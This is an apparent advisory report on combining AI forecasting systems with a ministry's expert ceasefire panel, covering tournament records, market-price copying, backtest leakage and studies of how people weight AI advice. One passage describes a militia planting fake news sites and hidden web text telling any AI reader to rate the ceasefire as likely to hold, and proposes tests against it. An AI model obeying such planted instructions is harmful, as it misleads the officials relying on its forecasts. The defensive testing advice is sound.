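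FutureEval doesn't have these faults because its professionals are current, can talk to one another and answer the same questions as the bots, but its result is nearly the same. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals led "by a large margin", but Metaculus made that statement before either of the 2026 results. Another criticism is that ForecastBench is too hard on the AI. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the benchmark compares one AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This matters less for Cassi's system, which already combines several models.

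Good Judgment also objects that many questions reward looking things up. Dataset questions do so by design, and the company argues that some market questions do too, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It says its clients bring problems that involve little data and situations that change quickly.

How much this matters depends on the panel's questions. The AI's tournament record is fair evidence of how well it will forecast whether a monitoring mission will report fewer than 100 deaths every week, because that is close to a dataset question. The record is weaker evidence for whether two governments will sign an extension, which is much less like a dataset question. FutureEval's spring results weakly support this distinction. The bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice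 questions. Metaculus warns against relying on this breakdown because there were only 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions.

Looking things up can also be harder, and more useful to a ministry, than the objection implies. De Neufville says Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board to answer one Cup question. He used to think people's tacit judgement mattered more. He now thinks forecasters often rely on it because the full analysis would take too long, and that an AI can do that analysis in half an hour.

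The tournaments provide much less evidence about long-range and conditional questions, which most of a ministry's hardest decisions involve. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years ahead, but most of those that have resolved so far had short horizons.

### Forecasts that follow the market price

When ForecastBench entrants answer a market question, the prompt includes the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Some models mostly repeat this price. The ForecastBench team found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices shown, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment cited this finding in April and again in July, when it complained that the institute's new announcement left it out.

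Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price as its forecast. The table shows the benchmark's index for market questions on 11 August 2026, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Anyone answering 0.5 every time | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone submitting the shown price unchanged | 70.9 |
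| Anyone submitting the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did barely better than a coin toss without the market price, and even when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it. These models are simple and have no access to news, so a system with good search should lose less accuracy without the price. But a system that scores 68 on the leaderboard could still be much less accurate on a question with no market.

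Few entrants improve on the market. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the market before the correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis, so their uncorrected results are more credible than if Dominus had picked them out by searching through all 527.

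The test is harsher than it first appears because it uses the price on the due date, which is more recent than the one in the prompt, although a system with web access could have looked up the newer price. Even against the price that entrants were shown, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries, about three quarters, did no better than copying that price.

The superforecasters also had the market price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Giving the AI the price is therefore not unfair to people, but it means the score measures how much a forecaster adds to an existing estimate.

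A Financial Times test, which Good Judgment summarises, shows the same dependence. It compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI matched the market, and its explanation of its forecast for the April 2026 meeting included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better than the market. In September 2025, for example, they stayed at 100 percent for a cut while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90. The Fed meets only about eight times a year, so it takes a long time to tell skill from luck in forecasts of its decisions.

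An AI that follows prediction markets is still useful to a ministry as a quick way to read them. But its forecast adds little to what an official could find on a public website, and there may be no market for it to follow on a question such as whether a militia will hand in its weapons.

### Why tests on past questions leak answers

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so developers often run a backtest, in which they give their system questions that have already resolved and tell it to use only what people knew at the time. If the system remembers the answer or finds it by searching, its score is a poor measure of its ability to forecast.

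A model's training data can include the answers to the questions used to test it. For example, a model trained on text up to the spring of 2026 may have been trained on reports of how a ceasefire question from 2025 turned out. Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't work well. The Metaculus review cites an experiment that measured a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't have it.

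Search can also reveal the answer, even when the system only asks for pages published before a set date. Search engines sometimes get dates wrong, and a page published in May can include a box of related headlines from July. A model may also misunderstand which date it should forecast from.

When two forecasters have similar scores, a small leak of answers into a backtest can account for the difference. Alur and colleagues reported a backtest score of 0.108 for their system on ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). If a forecaster whose true score was 0.111 saw the answers to 3 percent of the questions and got those exactly right, its score would fall to 0.108. Alur and colleagues built a tool to detect leaks, which found them in 1.65 percent of search results. Each forecast draws on many results, so the share of affected questions could be higher.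 They also ran a live test on 64 market questions, where no leak was possible, but said it was too small to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

An older claim held up less well. Phan and colleagues reported that their system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the system led only after a statistical correction that the team hadn't applied to the crowd, and another researcher, Halawi, found that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions.

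Backtests are useful during development. Some systems backtested with a strict cut-off date have later done well in live tournaments, although systems from makers who never backtest have done about as well. A ministry should give more weight to a supplier's live record than to a backtest, however large.

### Testing a system on the panel's questions

The safest test uses questions that are still open. Staff can run the AI forecaster on every question the panel is working on, on the day the panellists record their independent forecasts, and keep the results sealed until the questions resolve. The AI and the panel then forecast on the same date with the same public evidence, and nobody has to reconstruct what the panel would have thought. The comparison should also include the "nothing will change" rule, because a system that leans towards "no" can look skilful when most questions resolve "no",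 as 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions did in Metaculus's spring season.

If the ministry can't wait for the outcomes of new questions, staff can test the model on past questions whose outcomes became known after its training data end. They should use every such question from a given period, because a hand-picked set will tend to favour memorable events. Before looking at any scores, they should sort the questions into data-rich and data-poor groups, because a ceasefire panel learns little from a test made up mostly of exchange-rate questions. To compare the model with the panel, staff also need forecasts that panellists wrote down at the time.

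To keep the test from being skewed by leaked outcomes, staff can first ask the model about each outcome with search switched off, and drop any question where its answer suggests the outcome was in its training data. They then give the system a saved collection of documents from before the forecast date, with no access to the live web. If the supplier can't work that way, staff should read the search logs for every forecast above 0.95 or below 0.05, where a leaked answer is most likely to show. They should look closely at any case where the system was nearly certain of an event, such as a ceasefire's collapse, weeks before anyone else.

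The test should use the exact set-up the panel will use, including the search tools and settings. When Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, the longer-reasoning version of each model did better. The set-up around the model also matters more than it used to. A simple one-prompt bot came second of 96 in mid-2025, but the best one-prompt bot in spring 2026 came 18th of 173. Testing costs little compared with a panel's time. The fifteen best bots in autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 a question to run, so a hundred questions would cost about $140.

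Staff should also review the AI's worst forecasts, since some come from faults that are easy to fix. One bot-maker found that a mistake about units had lost 80 points on a single question. Other bots have mistaken open questions for resolved ones and given near-certain answers. Two AI systems may differ more in how often they make such errors than in their judgement.

Choosing the system whose forecasts are closest to the panel's would be a mistake, because only outcomes can show which system is more accurate. Metaculus once tuned a bot's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to those of the site's human crowd. The tuned bot matched the crowd more closely, but in live forecasting it averaged 2.76 points a question, while the untuned version averaged 4.71. A few dozen outcomes may be enough to identify a broken forecaster, but they won't show which of two good forecasters is more accurate,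 which will be a problem for the later review of the arrangement.

Suppose a ceasefire question given to the AI forecaster is also trading on a prediction market at 0.60. Staff can check whether the AI is copying that price by comparing its forecasts with and without access to the market, then giving it a false price.

| What the system can see | Its forecast | Share of the distance to the price it moved |
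|---|---|---|
| No market price | 0.40 | – |
| The real price, 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.18 of 0.20, or 90% |
| An invented price, 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 of 0.20, or 80% |

This system mostly repeats whatever price it finds. A system that moved a quarter of the way toward the price would be using the market as one piece of evidence among several. The comparison works best on questions priced between about 0.10 and 0.90, because an independent forecaster would often land close to a price near 0 or 1 anyway. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

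The panel's own forecasts can leak into the AI's in the same way. If the ministry published a forecast of 0.675 last month and newspapers repeated it, the AI may find that number in its search and move its own forecast towards it. The organiser would then be combining the panel's forecast with a partial copy of it, and any agreement between the two would be weaker evidence that they are right. Staff can block the ministry's website, search the logs for the panel's name, and run the AI before each new panel forecast comes out.

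Someone may also try to mislead the system. A militia that wants foreign governments to believe it is keeping a truce could set up a dozen news sites reporting that its fighters have withdrawn. It could also add text to a web page that people can't see but that tells any AI reading the page to give the ceasefire a high probability of holding. In a thinly traded prediction market, a modest bet could shift the price, and with it the forecast of any system that copies the price. Averaging ten runs of the system gives little protection if all ten use the same false reports.

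The tournaments don't measure how much false reports sway a system's forecasts, so staff have to test this themselves. They can add invented reports to the saved documents for a few questions and see how far the forecasts move. A move from 0.40 to 0.45 after one unconfirmed story is reasonable, but a move to 0.80 suggests that the system doesn't consider how reliable its sources are.

In regular use, staff can run the system once on the open web and once on a list of approved sources, and have a person read the evidence whenever the two forecasts differ by more than, say, 0.10. They shouldn't assume that the forecast from the approved sources is right, because a local radio station that isn't on the list may be the first to report shelling. They should also save a copy of every page the system reads, since a planted page may be gone by the time anyone asks about it.

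## How panellists change their forecasts after seeing an AI's

Suppose one of the eight panellists records a 0.70 chance that the ceasefire will hold, then revises it to 0.55 after the organiser shows her the AI's forecast of 0.40. The organiser knows that the AI influenced her, but not how. She may have judged the AI to be about as reliable as she is, or found a report in its reasoning that she had missed. She may also have drifted towards the last number she saw, which, unlike the other two, would clearly be a mistake.

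### Four responses to the same number

Anchoring means keeping one's estimate too close to a number one has already seen. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins 2025) recounts Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, published in 1974. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25 percent, and people who saw 65 guessed 45 percent. Any influence from the wheel was an error because its number was irrelevant to the question. It is much harder to say when a panellist has stayed too close to an AI's forecast, because that forecast does contain relevant information.

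Panellists defer when they adopt another source's forecast because they think it is more reliable, and do little reasoning of their own. Researchers call excessive deference to automated systems automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it: errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a panel makes an error of omission if the AI gives an outbreak a 0.02 chance of crossing a border and nobody then reads the hospital reports.

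People discount advice when they move towards it less than its quality deserves. A related habit, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of human judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

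Some people use advice only to confirm a first guess. A panellist whose own forecast is 0.70 takes an AI forecast of 0.75 as support and becomes more confident. If she had seen 0.40, she would have decided that the AI didn't understand the region.

| Response | A panellist whose own evidence points to 0.70 sees 0.40 | Sign in the panel's records |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | She starts from 0.40 and stops adjusting at 0.50 | People who saw the AI's number before forecasting end up closer to it than people who forecast first |
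| Deference | She enters 0.40 | Her forecasts match the AI's on every kind of question |
| Discounting | She enters 0.68 | She hardly moves, even on questions where the AI has the better record |
| Confirming a first guess | She stays at 0.70 | She moves when the AI supports her view and not when it contradicts her |

Researchers usually measure these effects with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

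weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (advice − first forecast)

The panellist who went from 0.70 to 0.55 after seeing the AI's forecast of 0.40 moved 0.15 of a possible 0.30, giving it a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the AI's forecast gives it a weight of 0, and adopting it gives it a weight of 1.

The measure requires a first forecast, so it can't detect anchoring in a panellist who saw the AI's number before forming a view. It also can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the reasons given with it. And many researchers count any value below 0 as 0, so a panellist who moves away from the AI's forecast, say from 0.70 to 0.75, gets the same score as one who ignored it.

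### When following the AI is reasonable

A high weight of advice is not in itself a bias, because the best weight depends on how accurate the two forecasters are. If a panellist's errors and the AI's are unrelated, the blend with the smallest expected error gives the AI this weight:

weight on the AI = panellist's error variance ÷ (panellist's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the panellist and the AI are equally accurate, she should move halfway to the AI's forecast. If her error variance is three times the AI's, she should move three quarters of the way. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models advice-taking with the same rule, using the accuracy that people believe each source to have. An observed weight can therefore be used to measure trust. Someone who gives an AI a weight of 0.14 is behaving as if its error variance were about six times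 her own.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared how far people moved their estimates towards advice with how far they should have moved. They asked 671 people to make a visual estimate, then gave them advice. Some were told that the advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, so they should have moved halfway towards it. Others were told that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of all 314, so they should have adopted it outright, because one more guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314. On average, the first group moved 24% of the way and the second group 34%. The second group gave the advice more weight but fell further short of the weight it deserved.

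Adopting the AI's forecast unchanged also makes sense when a panellist has no information that the AI lacks. A generalist who has read the same newspapers as the AI has little to add to its forecast of weekly conflict deaths. But if a colleague who has seen an intercepted message also adopts the AI's forecast, the panel loses what she knows.

Collins uses a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues to show how easily researchers can mistake sensible behaviour for anchoring. Online workers predicted, with an AI's help, whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the main task of one experiment, they reversed some of the AI's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58 percent. They counted workers who followed the reversed predictions as biased, though the workers were acting on what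 they had been told and had seen in practice. In the second experiment, they tried several ways of making people follow the AI less when it was wrong, and Collins notes that each also made people follow it less when it was right. Overall accuracy barely changed.

One bad outcome doesn't show that a panellist was wrong to follow the AI. To judge that, the organiser has to check whether moving towards the AI's forecast improves the panellist's score across many questions.

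### Eight months of forecasts on SAGE

Abeliuk and colleagues followed volunteers on SAGE, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition platform, through an eight-month tournament around 2018. Everyone saw charts of past data, and one group also saw a time-series model's forecast. Nobody in that group recorded a forecast before seeing the model's, so the researchers used the other group's forecasts as an estimate of what people would have believed without it. They then fitted the equation

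*y* = *a*·*x* + (1 − *a*)·*m*

in which *x* is a person's own belief, *m* is the model's forecast and *y* is the forecast the person submits. The average value of *a* was 0.86, so forecasters gave the model a weight of about 0.14.

The equation also implies that if everyone moves towards the same number, the variance of their forecasts shrinks to *a*² times its original value. The researchers report a fall in average variance from 0.073 to 0.052, but their notation assigns the larger figure to the people who saw the model's forecast, which would make it a rise. The labels appear to be swapped. If so, variance fell to 71 percent of its original value, which implies an *a* of 0.84, close to the 0.86 they estimated directly.

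Forecasters differ in how much weight they give a model's forecast. Abeliuk and colleagues ranked forecasters by their accuracy on 126 other questions that had no model forecast. They estimated that the better half gave the model a weight of about 0.15 when it did not confirm the group's prior belief and 0.20 when it did. For the weaker half, the weight roughly doubled, from 0.07 to 0.15. The better half also gave the model more weight on questions where it was outperforming people. Among the weaker half, that tendency was too small to distinguish from chance.

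The researchers concluded that a forecaster who could not tell which questions the model was good at did well to rely mainly on her own view, so they did not read the weight of 0.14 on the model's forecast as algorithm aversion. When they simulated a larger weight, accuracy improved on questions where the model was good but fell by at least as much on questions where it was poor. Relying on the model because it confirmed one's belief did harm mostly where the model was poor.

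The study doesn't show why the weights were low, because people could have the same *a* whether they were confident in their own view, distrusted the model or scrolled past its forecast. The researchers also warn that their results hold only where the model and the people are about equally good. A panellist today who gave the best language-model systems a weight of 0.14 on short-range questions would often be giving them too little weight.

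### Better individual forecasts and a worse crowd

The SAGE forecasters saw a number, whereas the 991 online workers in Schoenegger's experiment could talk to an assistant while they forecast six quantities, including migrant arrivals in Europe by sea and the rouble's exchange rate. The good and the overconfident assistants both ran on GPT-4-Turbo, but the overconfident one was told to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The comparison group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The table shows average errors, scaled to make the questions comparable.

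| | Good assistant | Overconfident assistant | Weak model, no forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Each group's median forecast, all six questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Each group's median forecast, without the Bitcoin question | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

In the Schoenegger study, the two assistants reduced individuals' errors by 24 to 28 percent across all six questions, and the overconfident one did no worse than the good one. This tie was due to one question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many participants seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price. The overconfident assistant's users gave a median answer about 100,000 times higher, which happened to be much closer to the truth. Without that question, the good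 assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the overconfident one by 29 percent.

The bottom row of the table matters most for a panel. People with the overconfident assistant were individually more accurate than the comparison group, but their median forecast had nearly twice the error of that group's median. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose eight panellists and an AI make forecasts with unrelated errors, each with variance 1, and every panellist then moves halfway to the AI's forecast.

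| Error variance | Before seeing the AI | After moving halfway |
|---|---|---|
| One panellist | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average of eight, unrelated errors | 0.125 | 0.28 |
| Average of eight, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Each panellist's forecast improves when she moves it toward the AI's, because she is averaging two independent views. But all eight forecasts then share the AI's error, and averaging them can't remove it. The panel average becomes more than twice as bad if the panellists' own errors are unrelated, but it improves if those errors are correlated at 0.5, which is more realistic for specialists who read the same cables. The calculation assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the panellists', and the improvement would be smaller if the AI and the panellists relied on the same reports.

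Fügener and coworkers also found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate, according to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026).

Schoenegger's evidence on the crowd's accuracy is weak. Across all six questions, the group with the overconfident assistant had the most accurate median forecast. That result reverses only when the Bitcoin question is excluded, which the researchers decided to do after seeing the data. They conclude that AI help did not consistently harm or improve the crowd. The group with the good assistant had a median error of 0.11, against 0.15 for the comparison group, so there is no sign that good advice did harm. Because the comparison group could also consult a model, the experiment doesn't show how people with no AI would have done.

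The participants did not simply copy the assistant's forecasts. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant directly, it overestimated migrant arrivals by 471 percent and the month's AI papers by 322 percent. Its users still made slightly smaller errors than the comparison group on migrants and clearly smaller errors on papers. They may have rejected absurd numbers, or the conversation may have made them think harder. The participants did not record forecasts before talking to the assistant, so the data can't show which.

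### Three styles of working with a model

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, a pilot study by Vivienne Ming, tries to separate people by how they used AI. The main study had 78 participants in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and the other fourteen each had one of four language models. Each team answered ten Polymarket questions, and each member entered a forecast. Ming then sorted the people who had a model into three groups. "Automators" took the model's answer with little reasoning of their own, "validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" went back and forth with it, questioning its reasoning and their own.

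| Group | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The validators scored worse than the 25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get, which is very surprising because they had a competent model at hand. If the result is real, using an AI to confirm a first guess is much riskier than deferring to it.

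The gap may not be this large, for several reasons. Ming assigned the styles afterwards, based on how people had worked, so the groups may differ in ability, effort or interest as much as in method. Two of the groups have nine people each, and because participants worked in threes, each group could come from as few as three teams, whose members shared questions and discussions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the validators runs from 20.6 to 42.7. The paper describes the cyborgs as matching or exceeding the market, but their mean of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. The study also did not tightly control the timing of forecasts relative to the market price, which Ming plans to fix in a larger replication.

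The automators' score is also odd, because if they had copied their models' answers, they should have scored about as well as the models. They averaged 10.4, which is worse than the 7.1 that the weakest of the four models scored alone. They must have changed the answers for the worse, or got worse answers in conversation than the models gave when asked in a standard way. An organiser who thinks a panellist is just copying the AI's forecast should check that the two forecasts match.

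Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. This prevented copying but also removed its benefit. The participants who would otherwise have copied scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. Nearly everyone disliked using the model.

A larger experiment suggests that the validators' result is less typical. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave AI advice to 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. They tested whether chatbots, which tend to agree with their users, would push people further in the direction they already leaned, as most of the experts they surveyed expected. On average, the advice instead moved people away from their first leanings, though the effect weakened when the researchers made the AI more sycophantic. A panellist who types "I think the truce will hold, do you agree?" into a chatbot invites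 a sycophantic answer. Her view can't influence a forecast that staff obtained in advance with a fixed question.

### Why the weights differ so much between studies

The figures from 2026 look like a big rise in trust compared with the 0.14 from SAGE. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people on a university course play a city manager who forecasts things such as the number of applications to a grant programme. Players read a card of information, made a forecast, received advice and forecast again. When one source advised them, they gave its advice a weight of 0.65 if it was an AI described as the city's own system, and 0.55 if it was an AI described as a personal assistant or a human expert. The intervals around these estimates are wide and overlap heavily. When both AIs advised them, players gave a weight of 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the assistant.

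But Liu and Sinchaisri also calculated the weight of advice in the usual way, by averaging each person's weight, and got 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, with the human expert now highest. The two methods differ because the larger figures come from a single line fitted to all the rounds, which gives more influence to rounds where the first forecast was far from the advice. Suppose two panellists see an AI forecast of 0.40. One moves from 0.70 to 0.50, a weight of 0.67, and the other moves from 0.45 to 0.44, a weight of 0.20. The average of the two weights is 0.43, but the fitted line gives 0.65 because the first panellist started further from the AI's forecast and so has more influence on the line.

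| Study | Who | Advice | Weight on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abeliuk and colleagues | Tournament volunteers | Time-series model | 0.14, inferred by comparing groups |
| Logg and colleagues | Mostly online workers | A number labelled as an algorithm's | 0.34 to 0.50, averaged over people |
| Liu and Sinchaisri | 69 people on a university course | A scripted number labelled as an AI's | 0.38 to 0.41, averaged over people; 0.55 to 0.65 from a fitted line |

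The 2026 weights fall inside the range that Logg and colleagues found before ChatGPT existed, when measured the same way. The studies therefore give little support to the idea that people trust AI forecasts much more now than they did then, but they don't rule it out, because nobody has run the same experiment at both dates.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the remaining gap. SAGE's volunteers had the open web and months to form a view, and many of the model's forecasts were no better than theirs. The city managers had one card about an unfamiliar problem, and the experimenters had written the advice in advance. Anyone would rely more on advice in the city managers' position. A ministry's specialists, who have followed a ceasefire for years, are closer to the SAGE volunteers in what they know, but the advice they get is closer in quality to what the city managers received.

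The label on advice also affects how much weight people give it. In several experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same number but told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The "algorithm" label raised the weight by 0.12 to 0.16, a preference the researchers call algorithm appreciation. They asked 119 academics to predict one of these results, and on average the academics expected the opposite. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, had 1,500 people estimate the size of crowds in photographs and found that the preference for algorithms grew when the task got harder. In one experiment, giving people advice that was double the true number lowered the weight by about 0.11 when the advice was labelled as a crowd's and 0.14 when it was labelled as an algorithm's. Neither reduction was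 large for a number that was wrong by a factor of two.

Algorithm aversion appears mainly after people have seen the machine make mistakes, or when the alternative is their own judgement. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 288 people predicted students' test scores and could choose to rely on a statistical model. They knew that its average error was 17.5 percentiles. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and on average they used less than half of the adjustment allowed. Collins reanalysed the data and found that these small adjustments neither improved nor worsened the model's accuracy. People who could instead change half of its forecasts by any amount made them less accurate.

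A panel that meets every month will see the AI get a forecast wrong, probably on a memorable question. Staff can limit panellists' overreaction by showing them the AI's record next to the panel's own, split by type of question. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend something similar, because the forecasters who did best could tell when the model was likely to help.

### Professionals and officials

Most of this evidence comes from students and online workers. The closest match to a ministry's panel is another experiment by Logg and colleagues, in which 70 US national security professionals and 301 online workers answered the same questions. They estimated a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016,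 and whether Britain would formially begin leaving the EU by July 2017. For the three events, participants received as advice the average forecast from a tournament that followed the Good Judgment Project. Some were told it was the forecasters' average, and others were told it was an algorithm's estimate.

The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the 0.30 typical in such studies. When the advice carried the algorithm's label, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than those of the online workers, who had less forecasting experience but gave the advice more weight.

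Three events are too few to show how much accuracy the professionals lost by discounting the advice, so that finding is weaker than the finding that they discounted it. On the ordinary Brier scale, the advice scored 0.04 on Tesla, 0.21 on Brexit and 0.77 on the sanctions. The tournament had given the sanctions a 12 percent chance, but the US imposed them two days before the deadline, so on that question it was better to ignore the advice. The professionals were also told only that the advice came from "an algorithm", and scepticism towards an unexplained number is sensible in intelligence work.

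Doctors behave in a similar way. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares its own participants with professional radiologists who received an AI's probability that a patient had a disease such as pneumonia. Both groups moved towards the AI and still gave weight to their first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate. The radiologists' performance did not improve on average. An overconfident person starts with an estimate that is too extreme and then gives it too much weight.

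*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that people gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51 and relied on it more under time pressure. A panel with an hour to advise on a border clash may therefore follow its AI more closely than it would in a monthly meeting, even if the AI is no more accurate.

Kahn and colleagues provide some evidence that training helps. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the system's reliability. But the cadets were student volunteers from one course, not serving officers, and the public's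 answers came from a separate, earlier survey. The researchers say they can't prove that the cadets' training made the difference. The task also differs from forecasting, because a trained eye can check at once whether a target in a picture has been identified correctly.

The professionals in these studies mostly erred by giving advice too little weight, but that may change as panels get used to an accurate AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A panel is likely to check its AI less after six months of accurate forecasts. No study has yet compared serving officials' forecasts before and after they saw a modern AI forecaster's probabilities, so a ministry will have to use its own panel's records to learn how panellists respond.

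### What the weights do to the ceasefire panel

The table shows how the eight forecasts change if each panellist gives the AI's 0.40 a weight of 0.14, as on SAGE, or 0.5, near the upper end of the averages measured person by person.

| Weight on the AI | Panel forecast | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation | Brier score if it holds | Brier score if it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.55 and 0.85 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.456 |
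| 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.53 and 0.79 | 0.078 | 0.132 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.48 and 0.63 | 0.045 | 0.214 | 0.289 |

If the ministry plans to withdraw its aid workers when the probability falls below 0.60, they will stay if the panellists give the AI's forecast a weight of 0.14 and leave if they give it a weight of 0.5. The decision then depends on how much the panellists were willing to listen to the AI, which the ministry can't tell from the final probability alone.

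The narrower spread can also mislead. When every panellist gives the AI's forecast a weight of 0.5, the spread halves and all eight forecasts fall between 0.48 and 0.63, even though the panellists' own views of the conflict differ as much as before. An official who sees only those eight numbers would reasonably conclude that the specialists had reached a similar view from their separate knowledge of the conflict.

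The average weight can also be one that no panellist gave the AI's forecast. Suppose the panellists at 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 all defer to the AI and enter 0.40, while the other four ignore it and stay at 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. The average weight is again 0.5 and the panel forecast is again 0.54, but the standard deviation has risen to 0.16 and the panel appears to be split into two camps. To tell this panel from one in which everyone moved halfway, the organiser needs each person's forecast from before and after seeing the AI's. The organiser may then need to remind the four who deferred of what they know about the conflict, and show the AI's record to the four who did not move.

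## Whether to show the panel the AI forecast or keep it separate

Suppose staff have the AI forecaster's probability of 0.40 before the eight ceasefire specialists start work. They can show it to the panellists with the evidence, before anyone forecasts. They can show it after each panellist has recorded an independent forecast, and let people revise. Or they can keep it from the panel, and the organiser can combine it with the panel's forecasts mathematically.

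All three procedures could give the minister the same number, but they differ in how much the organiser can find out about where it came from. If panellists see the AI's forecast and give it half the weight, the panel forecast is 0.54. If they never see it and the organiser gives the two forecasts equal weight, the combined forecast is also 0.54.

| Procedure | What the organiser has at the end | Main risk |
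|---|---|---|
| Show it first | Eight forecasts that the AI has influenced by an unknown amount | Nobody can work out what the panel would have thought without it |
| Show it after | Eight independent forecasts and eight revised ones | Panellists may barely revise, or the organiser may count the AI twice |
| Keep it separate | Eight independent forecasts and the AI's own | No panellist can spot a mistake in the AI's reasoning |

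### What the SAGE trial found

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition tried two of these procedures, showing the AI forecast first and keeping it separate, on real questions from April to November 2019. Benjamin and colleagues report SAGE's results on 398 questions about subjects such as battle deaths, flu cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned SAGE's 547 users to three groups. IARPA's test team ran a control group of another 538 people on a different platform. Everyone came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, and SAGE's users earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts.

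The table shows individuals' scores, which the researchers rescaled so that each question had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better.

| Group | People | What they saw | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | No charts or models | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | 190 | Charts of past figures and news articles | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
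| Models | 158 | The same, plus a time-series model's forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Interactive | 199 | The same, plus settings they could change | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The average user gained almost nothing from the model. The mean scores of the data group and the models group differ by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Skilled forecasters, whom the researchers represent by the 25th percentile, gained more. On the 177 of 398 questions that had charts and models, they scored −0.618 with the model's forecast, against −0.545 for skilled people in the control group (lower is better). Because the best scores improved while the mean hardly moved, some people probably did worse with the model than they would have without it. The interactive group rarely used its extra settings, so a ministry has little reason to pay for elaborate controls.

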